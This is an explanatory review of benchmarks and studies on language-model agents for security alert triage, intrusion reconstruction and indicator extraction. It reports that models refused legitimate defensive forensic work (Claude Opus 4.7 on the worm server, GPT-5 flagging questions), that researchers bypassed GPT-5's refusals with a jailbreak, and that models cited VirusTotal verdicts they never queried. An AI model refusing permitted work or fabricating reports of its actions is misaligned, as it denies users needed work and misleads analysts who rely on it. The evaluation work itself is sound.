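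The most likely reason the Strategist did so much better than Direct-Prompt, which is also a single agent on GPT-4.1, is its instructions. It is told that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and that it should try different searches when the first ones return little. It is also told that, for scans, the alert's own text is often the only sign of an attack, and that finding no related events does not make the alert harmless. This advice is sensible and a team could give it to any agent, but Tsegai and colleagues refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated company and the same attack. Scans also produced 223 of the 225 attack alerts in the test, so advice about scans was bound to help.

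### Two rules would have done better

A more basic difficulty is that two Wazuh rules produced only attack alerts, according to the paper's breakdown. One rule fires when a web server returns an error for a bad request, such as a request for a page that doesn't exist, and it produced 187 alerts. The other fires on repeated errors of this kind from one source, and it produced 33.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | F1 |
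|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | about 1 | 0.744 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.958 |
| Escalate the two web-server rules, dismiss the rest | 5 | 0 | 0.989 |

Tsegai and colleagues publish the breakdown and note that the attack alerts are concentrated in these rules, but they don't compare their agents with any fixed rule. They exclude trained classifiers because these need labelled examples from the organisation in question. The same objection applies to the shortcut in the table, because using it requires knowing in advance which rules fire only during attacks.

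Ranking alerts by severity requires no such knowledge, because whoever wrote each rule has already given it a severity level. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this ranking on alerts from the same version of the simulated company. They measured it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Severity alone scored 0.99 on the Wazuh alerts. Successful mail logins, all harmless, and web-server errors, all from the attack, together made up 93% of these alerts.

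But severity is not generally a good guide. On alerts from Suricata, a network monitoring tool in the same simulated company, it scored 0.81, and its average across eight data sets was only 0.72. Uetz and colleagues did better by combining severity with the number and variety of alerts that occur close together. Their combined score averaged 0.92 on data it had not been fitted to, and an ordinary desktop computer can score about 400 alerts a second. They argue that anyone proposing a language model for triage should show that it beats this kind of baseline by enough to justify the cost. Tsegai and colleagues have not shown this for AIDA.

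AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from directory guessing and WordPress scanning, but only one of the other five attack alerts. It missed all three from the service scan and one of the two sudo alerts, which mark the point where the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but a SOC would care much more about such alerts than about the hundredth one from a web scan.

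A second test, on another version of the simulated company, is somewhat more reassuring. The attack included a webshell, password cracking and data theft, and only 20 of the 337 alerts belonged to it. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues don't break those 20 down by rule, so a simple rule might have done as well in this test too.

ALERT-BENCH still gives a fair comparison of the five approaches, which had the same alerts, model and tools. The transcripts are useful whatever the mix of alerts, since an agent that treats an empty search result as a sign of safety will probably do the same elsewhere. The shortcut makes the agents' failure more striking. They dismissed up to 70% of the attack alerts, although the web errors came in two bursts within two minutes and the agents had a tool for finding spikes. On a real website, people follow dead links and search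 engines request old pages all day, so the two rules would raise many false alarms and an agent's ability to investigate would matter more.

The miss rates are a poor guide to how many intrusions a SOC would overlook, because all 225 attack alerts came from one campaign. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, and any one could have led an analyst to the attacker. When an intrusion sets off only one alert, like the one in the payroll clerk's account, and the agent dismisses it, there is no other alert to lead an analyst to the attacker.

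### When everything is uncertain

An agent can also avoid missing attacks by never ruling a case benign. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini found every malicious case in a Norwegian experiment but classified "every benign case as uncertain". In practice, an analyst would have to review all those cases.

The experiment, from *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), is much smaller than the news report suggests. It used one malicious case and one benign case, each with 30 minutes of logs from a web server. The researchers invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and ran each model 100 times on each case. The model chose from a set of prepared searches, summarised the results, and then classified the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain.

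| Model | Attack logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Harmless logs: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |

A hundred runs on the same logs show how consistent a model is, but they test it on only one example. GPT-5-mini may be unable to clear any alert, or it may have been unable to resolve something in this particular half hour. It still separated the two cases perfectly, because it never called the attack uncertain. A team could benefit from putting uncertain alerts in a slower queue, but it would save no work if analysts had to read every alert with equal care. The university SOC in Florida had a milder version of this problem.

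Eilertsen and colleagues also gave the models only the alert and a short statistical summary of the logs, without any searches. No model called the attack malicious in any of its 100 runs. They write that all the models wrongly classified it as benign, but in their results only Gemma did so in every run. GPT-5-mini called it uncertain every time, Claude 3 Haiku 99 times and Qwen3 65 times. The difference matters because a SOC keeps an alert open after an uncertain verdict and closes it after a benign one.

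### Results with newer models

GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the Norwegian experiment used small or old models. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on 300 of their alerts with newer models that anyone can download. The small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, catching 50 of the 54 attack alerts with one false alarm. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 of them. A team that changes the model inside an agent therefore has to test the agent again and can't rely on the model's size.

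Other tests cover stronger commercial models. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught four of the five attacks among 35 alerts from an older data set. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the most recent and informative experiment, which tested Google's Gemini 4 in November in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation has 26 types of attack and many harmless activities that resemble them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

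Canale counts an attack as lost only if the model closes every alert from it, which is closer to what a SOC needs to know than a count of alerts. Conventional software first combined weak signals into alerts and detected 39 of 73 attacks. Gemini 4 then triaged those alerts.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 | 0 of 39 |
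| Gemini 4, given the evidence | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, searching with tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

In one researcher's simulation, Gemini 4 on a low reasoning setting removed nine-tenths of the false alarms but also hid nearly a third of the detected attacks from the analysts. Letting the model run its own searches recovered three of those attacks but almost tripled the number of remaining false alarms. No answer cited an event missing from the material supplied, so invented evidence did not cause the errors. A more thorough reasoning setting might do better, but the results suggest that the problem of dismissed attacks has persisted since GPT-4.1.

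Canale then limited which alerts the model could close. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to an analyst, and the model could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The conventional software also improved by linking related people, machines and services. Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

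Much of this improvement came from the better software, which raised several alerts for each attack. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The confidence limit prevented four attacks from being dismissed. However, it relies on the model's own estimate of its confidence. A small model that Canale had trained for triage gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the limit never stopped it from closing an alert. In three further simulated periods with the same limits, Gemini 4 missed four of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on its verdict.

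## How completely can agents reconstruct an intrusion?

Once an analyst accepts that an alert is real, the team has to work out what the intruder did. Agents can now do much of this work, but they rarely finish it. In a July 2026 test on ten compromised servers, the best model averaged 72.4%, and none of the 23 models both found everything and planned a full repair on any server.

A reconstruction has to establish how the intruder got in, which other machines and accounts they reached, what they left behind so that they could return, and what they took or damaged, because the repair depends on all of these. If the payroll clerk's intruder guessed the password, changing it closes that way in, but if malware on the clerk's laptop stole the password, it will steal the new one too. A forwarding rule in the mailbox would keep sending the intruder mail after the change. The company also can't say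 whose data the intruder saw until it knows which messages they opened.

A persistence mechanism is something an intruder leaves behind in order to return. A typical one is an extra line in a file that the computer reads at start-up. It may do nothing for weeks and so trigger no alert, in which case an investigator will find it only by searching the places where one can be hidden.

### What two alerts left out

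Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, built their test by breaking into cloud servers of their own and copying the disks afterwards. One server ran Redis, a database program, with full administrator rights, and Redis accepted commands from anyone on the internet without a password. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker made Redis write the attacker's own SSH key into the administrator's account. SSH is the usual way to log in to a Linux server from elsewhere, and a key does the job of a password.
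2. The attacker logged in and opened a reverse shell, a connection from the server back to the attacker's machine that carries commands.
3. The attacker installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, named it after a routine Redis process and forged its date so that it wouldn't stand out on a timeline.
4. The attacker added a scheduled task, a script that runs at every SSH login and a start-up script posing as part of Redis.

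The server's security product raised two alerts, one for the reverse shell and one for its outgoing connection. The product's vulnerability scan found nothing, because the attacker had exploited a bad setting, not a software flaw. Its configuration check flagged nothing either. An analyst who responded only to the alerts would end the shell and block the outside address. The miner would still be on the disk, the attacker could log in with the key from a different address, and Redis would still be open to everyone else.

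Most of the agents did look further and found the key, the start-up script and the dangerous Redis settings. They did worse on the miner, averaging 1.5 marks out of 3, compared with 2.9 on another server where an alert named the miner. Only two models, both from Alibaba's Qwen3.7 series, noticed that an ordinary account called "deploy" could run commands as administrator without a password. No model got full marks for a systematic search for persistence mechanisms.

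The forged date may have made the Redis miner harder to recognise, so the missing alert may not be the only reason for the lower score. The other server allows a better comparison. The attacker left a scheduled task there, which set off an alert, and a line in the administrator's shell start-up file, which didn't. All 23 models found the scheduled task, but 15 missed the start-up line completely.

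### What 23 models found on ten servers

Each agent in SecRespond received a read-only copy of a server's disk, along with the alerts, the vulnerability scan and the configuration check. It had to write reports on the intrusion, the vulnerabilities and the configuration, plus a repair plan and a log of its progress. All the models ran in OpenCode, a free program that gives a model access to a command line. Wang and colleagues chose the attacks to resemble those on 372 real compromised cloud servers, and designed them so that only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions would set off an alert.

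The marking uses 280 checkpoints, each for one specific thing on one server. For detection, an agent gets one mark each for finding the problem, citing evidence and tracing the problem to the right cause. For planning, it gets one mark if the repair is correct and another if the repair is complete.

| Model | Detection | Planning | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers) | 79.0% | 65.7% | 13.3 |
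| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 17.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 75.6% | 58.8% | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 23.3 |
| Average of all 23 models | 67.5% | 47.2% | 20.3 |

The 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 is the average of its two scores and covers only nine servers. On the tenth, which a worm had entered through a malicious software package, the model refused on safety grounds in every attempt and produced no report. On the nine servers it investigated, it leads every other model by more than four points. If the refusal counts as zero, its average falls to 65.1%, which puts it in seventh place. The lower average is probably more useful to a team in the middle of an incident.

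The agents were much better at finding the attacker's files, processes and network addresses (average detection score 75.4%) than at finding persistence mechanisms (58.8%). For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran a conventional disk scanner, which matches files and settings against lists of known problems. It did far worse, scoring 43.6% on files, processes and addresses and 2.1% on persistence. The scanner did better on known vulnerabilities, where it scored 50%, higher than four of the 23 models.

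Within most model families, newer versions did better. Claude Opus rose from 69.5% to 79.0% on detection over three releases, and GLM gained 11 points in one release. But Kimi K2.6 planned worse than K2.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The best models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and probably score higher.

### Finding a problem and planning its repair

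Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. The agents usually proposed a correct first step, such as ending a malicious process or deleting a file, and then stopped. They often left stolen passwords unchanged, and they rarely proposed checking that a repair had worked or that the company's services still ran.

On one Windows server, the intruder guessed a weak helpdesk password over Remote Desktop, then took control of the machine through a service that the helpdesk account should not have been able to change. Most of the alerts came from later activity. Almost every model found the intruder's disguised service and the file of stolen credentials, but nearly all missed how the intruder had got in. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed changing the helpdesk password and restricting the service used to take control. Most of the other plans would have cleaned up the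 server but left it open to the same attack.

The gap depends partly on the marking. A correct but incomplete repair gets half the planning marks, while an agent that finds a problem and cites evidence for it but gets the cause wrong still gets two-thirds of the detection marks. The second planning mark also requires the plan to cover verification and side effects, but the instructions for the Linux servers didn't include either requirement. Some of the models might have covered them if told to. Part of the gap also arises because a model can't plan a repair for a problem it hasn't found.

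Wang and colleagues gave several models a written routine based on the practice of professional responders, with templates for the reports and the repair plan. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%, probably in part because the templates show a model what a complete plan looks like. But Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms also rose, from 68% to 88%. Finding these mechanisms requires searching the disk, so the routine seems to have made the model look in more places.

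The routine can also make a model stop too early. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model checked only the categories in the routine. Other studies address the separate question of whether an agent can choose a sound response, using methods designed for planning.

### How far the SecRespond scores can be trusted

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded the test and also took it. Wang and colleagues found no noticeable sign that the graders favoured models from their own families, which would have made the rankings unreliable. Any two graders gave the same mark on 72% to 75% of checkpoints, and they differed mainly in how strict they were with all models.

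A security expert also marked 60 checkpoints, reading ten agents' work for each, without seeing the models' marks. The average difference was 0.15 marks, with the models slightly stricter. The expert and the models were within one mark of each other in 98% of cases, but that is weak evidence of agreement on a scale of two or three marks. The small average difference is good evidence that the models applied the checklist as a person would. It doesn't show whether the checklist is complete, because the expert used the same one.

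A bigger limitation is that the test used only ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score ranged from 59.9% on one server to 90.8% on another, so a different set of ten could easily change the order of models that are a point or two apart. The test also provides little evidence of how well agents trace an attacker's movement between machines, because every case is the disk of a single server. The instructions stated that the server had been compromised, so the agents never had to decide whether an intrusion had occurred.

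### Investigations with the questions supplied

SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026), covers more kinds of evidence than SecRespond but gives the agent much more guidance. It has 25 investigations with 229 questions, adapted from exercises that train junior analysts. Tasks include finding a port scan in recorded network traffic, extracting a password from a copy of a computer's memory and working out what a malicious document does. The agent runs ordinary forensic tools from a command line and can install others.

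The study tested 11 models. The table lists six of them, with the share of questions on which each gave a wrong answer, gave up or ran out of steps.

| Model | Investigations fully solved (of 25) | Average share of questions solved | Wrong answer | Gave up | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 81.7% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 80.7% | 14.9% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
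| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71.0% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 57.9% | 19.2% | 25.8% | 0.4% |
| o3-mini | 1 | 41.1% | 58.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7.0% | 23.1% | 8.3% | 62.9% |

A model can answer over 80% of the questions but complete only a third of the investigations because it must get every question in an investigation right, and there are about nine on average. A model with an independent 82% chance on each question would get all nine right only about one time in six, or in about four of the 25 investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight, so its errors were somewhat concentrated in the harder cases. Even a fairly low error rate on single questions is enough to leave a mistake in most finished reports.

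Early mistakes also cause later ones. The study found that the two newest models failed mainly because an earlier answer was wrong or because they gave a tool the wrong command. An agent that can't extract a malicious PDF from the recorded traffic, for example, can't answer the later questions about what the PDF does.

As models have improved, wrong answers have come to make up a larger share of their failures. GPT-4o gave up more often than it gave a wrong answer, and Llama 3.1 8B mostly repeated the same commands until it ran out of steps. Wrong answers make up about three-fifths of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures and three-quarters of GPT-5's, although both models give fewer wrong answers than most of the older ones. When an agent gives up, the analyst knows that the question is still open, but can't spot a wrong answer without checking it.

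Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 71% of the questions about how the intruder got in and GPT-5 solved 67%, the second-lowest result for each among the seven most common question types. Both did best or nearly best on questions about scanning, which leaves an obvious pattern in network traffic. Persistence and movement between machines each had fewer than the ten questions needed for a separate result, so SIABench can't confirm the weakness that SecRespond found. Some other categories are also small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 33% of the questions on hard memory cases and 100% on hard network cases, but each of those categories contains only one exercise.

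GPT-5 also flagged some of the questions as violations of its usage policy, although the work was purely defensive. The researchers got round this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's safety rules. GPT-5's score therefore shows its capability rather than the performance a SOC would get, since few companies would want their incident response to depend on a jailbreak.

### Leading questions

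The original exercises often gave away part of the answer. One asked which address was responsible for the port scan, revealing that a scan had taken place. The researchers changed it to ask whether there was any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address was responsible. They removed similar hints from the other questions, such as the number of addresses to find or the type of file involved.

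Rewording the questions didn't always make the task harder. GPT-4o-mini got the original port-scan question wrong because it looked only at which address was involved in the most traffic. With the new wording, it counted connections to each port and found the right one. In another exercise, the original question mentioned a PHP file, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the address by searching the memory for ".php". Without that hint, it had to search through web addresses of every kind.

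Even the new questions reveal what to look for. An agent asked about port scanning will check for it, but in a real incident it would have to think of that itself. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to test the work of a junior analyst, who follows up specific questions from a senior one. The order of the questions helps too. When GPT-5 received all the questions for an exercise at once instead of one at a time, its average on network cases fell from 88% to 75%.

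### Leaked answers

The exercises come from public training sites, and solutions are available online, so a model may have seen the answers in training. The researchers reworded the descriptions, removed the names of companies and people, and renamed the files. They also tested some models on exercises published after the models' training data ended.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41 of 68 questions (60%) from seven new network exercises, compared with 69% on the benchmark's network exercises. GPT-4o solved 25 (37%), compared with 51%. The two sets of exercises have a similar mix of difficulty levels. The study concludes that leaked answers had little influence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead on both sets. But leaked answers could raise every model's score without changing the order, and both models did worse on the new exercises. With so few questions, chance could also explain the drop.

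GPT-5 solved 17 of 20 questions from four still newer exercises, which is close to its benchmark result. The questions seem to have been easy, since GPT-4o solved 15. The researchers didn't run this check for leaked answers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best result in SIABench, because its training data runs to July 2025 and there were few suitable exercises after that date.

A model also graded these answers by comparing them with the correct ones. Most answers are short facts, such as an address or a file name, so they are easier to grade reliably than SecRespond's long reports. But the researchers switched graders partway through, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash, when Google withdrew the older one. The switch could explain some of the difference between the older and newer models tested, but hardly the 24-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

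### Why the triage results look so good

SIABench also has 135 alerts for triage, of which 55 come from attacks and 80 are false alarms. GPT-5 caught 52 of the 55 attacks and mistook none of the false alarms for attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 54 attacks but misjudged seven false alarms. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini caught 47 and misjudged 34.

These results are far better than those on ALERT-BENCH, where simple agents dismissed 40% or more of the attack alerts. The models were newer, and the task was also easier. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, cut to about 10,000 packets, so the agent didn't have to work out which logs to search. Most of the attacks were also noisy, such as password guessing, attempts to overload a server and traffic from networks of hijacked devices. Some of the false alarms came with recordings of only harmless traffic.

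GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but its true false alarm rate could still be 3% or 4%. At the Illinois centre's volumes, that would mean hundreds or thousands of false alarms a day.

### Two other ways to test an investigator

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) had an agent search the logs of a simulated company. They drew each attack as a graph, in which lines connect related pieces of evidence. A language model then wrote questions from pairs of points on the graph, using one point as background and the other as the answer. A question might describe an alert about a suspicious sign-in and ask for an account that the same intruder used later. The agent had to find the connection by querying a database.

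The conference version of *ExCyTIn-Bench* has 57 tables of logs and 7,542 questions, all from one controlled Microsoft cloud environment. The large number of questions makes the scores precise for that environment, but they don't show how well agents would do in others. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1. In October 2025, the journalist Laura French reported 34.4% for Grok 4, 30.2% for Qwen 3 and 8.5% for Microsoft's small Phi-4. Google's Gemini models were missing because Google's terms don't allow such tests. Microsoft (2025) reported that ways of prompting a model to reason more carefully reached 56.3%, and that newer models came close to that.

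*CyberSOCEval* (2025) gives a model a report and asks multiple-choice questions about it. The model has no tools and nothing else to search. Some reports record what a piece of malware did when researchers ran it in an isolated system, and others describe known attackers. Language models wrote the malware questions and people checked them. According to the trade site Cyber Security News, models from 2025 answered about 15% to 28% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of the questions about attackers.

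A question can have several correct options, and the model has to pick all of them and no others, which helps explain why those scores look very low for multiple choice. The benchmark also uses a more lenient measure, described in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), which divides the number of options that the model's answer and the correct answer share by the number that appear in either. If the correct options are A, C and D and a model picks A and C, it scores 0 on the strict measure and 0.67 on the lenient one.

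| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRespond | A server's disk, alerts and scan results | Three reports, a repair plan and a progress log | Three models mark 280 checkpoints | 72.4% (Claude Opus 4.7, July 2026, nine of ten servers) |
| SIABench | Files from an incident and a series of questions | Short answers | One model compares them with the correct answers | 81.7% of questions, 8 of 25 cases complete (Claude Sonnet 4.5, March 2026) |
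| ExCyTIn-Bench | A database of logs and one question | One answer | Comparison with a point on the attack graph | 0.606 |
| CyberSOCEval | A report and answer options | A choice of options | All and only the correct options | About 28% on malware, 53% on threat reports (2025 models) |

The scores in the last column can't be ranked against each other. A model that earns 60% in SecRespond has probably done more than one that earns 80% in SIABench, because it had to decide what to look for. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) similarly argues that CyberSOCEval's multiple-choice questions don't require a model to extract evidence from raw records. CyberSOCEval can still show whether a model understands a malware report it is given, which is useful to know when an agent built on that model fails.

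### Searching raw logs without an alert

The worst results come from threat hunting, where nobody tells the agent which events are suspicious. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records that included an attack. The agents had to search it and submit the exact time of every malicious event. The test covered 26 simulated attack campaigns, made from recordings of 105 real attack procedures.

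Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models in April 2026, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse, and no model found every event in any run. To pass, a model had to flag at least half the events for every type of attacker activity, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for five of 13 types, and the other four models did so for none.

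One stolen password can leave hundreds of log records, and an analyst who learns of a few can find the rest. A hunter can therefore be useful without flagging every event, and finding 3.8% of the events doesn't mean that the model missed 96% of the attacks. The model found half the events for five types of activity but only 3.8% overall, so most of the events probably belong to the other types. A SOC would learn more from the number of campaigns, out of 26, that the model noticed at all. Missing events matter more for a full reconstruction, however, because any of them could show how the intruder got in.

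Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that a later round, with 11 models and more than 880 runs, reached the same conclusion, and no model passed. The agents could make at most 50 searches per hunt, so they would have had to read at least 1,500 records per search to cover them all. Instead, they had to guess what an attack would look like and filter for it. A person would have to do the same, but might reasonably expect more than 50 searches.

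The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI systems for security operations. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the three researchers and told SecurityBrief US that the problem lies in context and system design as well as in the models. Simbian would benefit if customers believed that. The SecRespond experiment with the written routine gives the claim some independent support, because the same models found more when they had better instructions. But the agents in that experiment knew an intruder had entered the server, and they usually had at least a couple of alerts to start from.

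## What errors do models put into indicators and incident summaries?

An agent that finds the right evidence can still report it incorrectly. It may give an address that appears in no log, change a character in a file hash, describe a harmless server as the attacker's, or leave out the most important fact. Software can catch most invented and altered indicators by comparing the text with the logs, but it can't reliably catch omissions or real details given the wrong role, because everything in the text may still match the logs.

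### Four kinds of error

Models can invent indicators that have no basis in the evidence. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the indicators in malicious scripts. One example of a false answer is the domain downprofits.ru, which appeared in neither the script nor the model's instructions.

An altered indicator is a real one that the model copied incorrectly. In one example, the model reported the domain 24sports.ca as sports.ca, which could belong to somebody with no connection to the attack.

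An error is harder to spot when the model reports a real detail but mislabels it. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that listed the ID of a commit, a saved change to a program's code, as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. The two look alike because Git, the usual tool for tracking code changes, normally computes commit IDs with SHA-1 too, so both are 40 characters long.

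AI-written summaries can omit facts the reader needs. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Google in which analysts compared AI-written summaries with human ones. One AI summary described an exposed access key but didn't mention that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using it.

An indicator's role often determines the response. A team can block a domain that the attacker registered. But if the attacker broke into an ordinary company's website and used one page of it, blocking the whole domain would cut off a legitimate business. *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, by the security vendor SentinelOne, recommends more precise measures in that case, such as blocking single web addresses. Reports don't always make the role clear, so SentinelOne's experts accepted more than one label for some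 indicators, and its models may answer "None" when there is too little evidence.

### Why file hashes are easily damaged

A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters and an older MD5 hash has 32. Even a small change to a file produces a completely different hash, so a hash can identify one exact file. A hash with one wrong character therefore almost certainly matches no file.

A language model copies a hash in short pieces, called tokens, predicting each one from the text before it. In an ordinary sentence, grammar and meaning help it choose the next token. A hash looks random, so the model can rely only on the original in its input. Suppose a model gets each character right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of copying a 64-character SHA-256 hash perfectly is then 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%, so roughly one hash in 16 contains an error. Real errors aren't independent, since a model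 may drop several characters at once or skip the hash entirely, but the example shows how a tiny error rate adds up over a long string.

Nothing about the damaged hash looks wrong, because any 64 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f form a valid SHA-256 hash. It has no check digit like the one that exposes most typing errors in a bank card number. A team that searches 5,000 machines for the altered hash will find nothing and may conclude that the malware hasn't spread, much as the agents in ALERT-BENCH took an empty search for a sign of safety. An altered internet address may instead lead the team to block an uninvolved party, since most combinations of four numbers are somebody's address.

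Peterson (2025), a student at the SANS Technology Institute, tested this kind of copying in *Trust But Verify*. Peterson gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o a set of 200 indicators (MD5 hashes, web addresses and IP addresses) to rewrite in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information between security tools. Every output was valid STIX, but the values were often missing or wrong. Gemini did better overall, and both models had the most trouble with hashes, which they frequently left out or changed.

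A program that imports STIX would have accepted all of this, because it checks the format, not whether the values are correct. The errors were also inconsistent, so no simple rule could correct them afterwards. Both models were no longer new when the study came out in July 2025, and newer ones probably copy more accurately. But this task doesn't need a language model, because a short script can put 200 values into a template without changing any of them.

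Newer models still miss indicators when the layout is difficult. SentinelOne tested five models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on threat reports containing 343 indicators. Some models missed indicators in dense tables, such as those that list several hashes of the same file in one row.

### How many reported indicators are wrong?

Models make more mistakes when they have to work out an indicator than when they only have to copy it. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested copying from published articles about attacks, using models that are now old. Of the indicators that GPT-4o extracted, 82% were correct, compared with 85% for o3-mini and 69% for a smaller model that the team had trained on security data.

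Kim and colleagues set a much harder task in September 2026. They collected 634 real malicious scripts and asked models to recover the indicators in each one by reading the code without running it. Two security experts worked out which web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file names each script contained. Malware writers often hide these indicators, for example by splitting an address into fragments, encoding it, or having the script compute it step by step.

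| How the script contains the indicator | Indicators | GPT-Terra found | Gemini-Pro found | Qwen3-8B found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain text | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| In fragments to join | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% | 27.8% |
| In a simple code | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Behind two such steps | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| Behind three or more steps | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Computed by the script's own logic | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% | 1.5% |

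Even GPT-Terra, which had the highest overall score, missed about 70 indicators that appeared in plain text in the script. About 31% of the indicators it reported were wrong, as were 36% of Gemini-Pro's. A team that fed these lists directly into a firewall would block many things unrelated to the attack.

Stronger models make fewer errors than weaker ones, but their errors take longer to check. When a small model can't work out an indicator, it often copies one of the examples from its instructions. Such copies made up 53% of the false indicators from an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, but only about 8% of those from the 480-billion-parameter version. An analyst would probably delete a copied example such as "cdn.example.test" at a glance. The strongest models more often report a near-copy of a real indicator, or part of one, which Kim and colleagues connect to language models'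 known difficulty with single characters. On the hardest indicators, these models also produce more believable values that they can't have taken from the script.

Some of the false indicators are real details that a model has wrongly labelled as signs of an attack. For example, malicious scripts often contact ifconfig.me, a public service that tells a computer its own internet address. Plenty of harmless software uses the same service, so blocking it would achieve little.

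*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) found far fewer invented indicators when it tested how well models recover IP addresses from disguised or encrypted code. The rate of hallucinated indicators was zero for Grok and Cohere, under 0.25% for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and 4.8% for Gemini. Some of the false answers were domain names instead of IP addresses, including auckland.ac.nz, which belongs to a New Zealand university, and variants of wikipedia.org. In other cases, a model decoded part of the encrypted material and turned it into a plausible but wrong address.

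These rates don't contradict the 31% for GPT-Terra, because Kim and colleagues counted every wrong entry, including harmless services and incomplete web addresses, and the two groups used different code. A company that wants to know its own error rate will have to measure it on its own material.

### Lookups that never happened

A model can also claim to have run a check that it never ran. Elastic, which sells a SIEM with a built-in AI agent, wrote in 2026 that a model may tell an analyst that a malicious program is clean and cite a VirusTotal verdict without having queried VirusTotal. The analyst can't tell from the wording that the verdict is fabricated, because a real lookup would have led to the same kind of sentence. Elastic doesn't name a model or give a rate, but it lists fabricated verdicts among the failures that its tests consistently find.

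Elastic's evaluation looks for such claims by comparing each answer with a record of what the model did. Elastic plants traces of a simulated intrusion in a working copy of its product and gives every model the same 21 requests, three for each of seven kinds of task. For a hash lookup, the evaluation goes as follows:

1. The model receives a hash and has to report VirusTotal's verdict.
2. The software records every tool call, including the hash that the model submitted and the result that came back. In one published case, 65 antivirus engines flagged the file and three did not.
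3. The software removes the model's name from the answer and the record.
4. A judge, either a person or another model, compares the answer with the record and with the known correct verdict.

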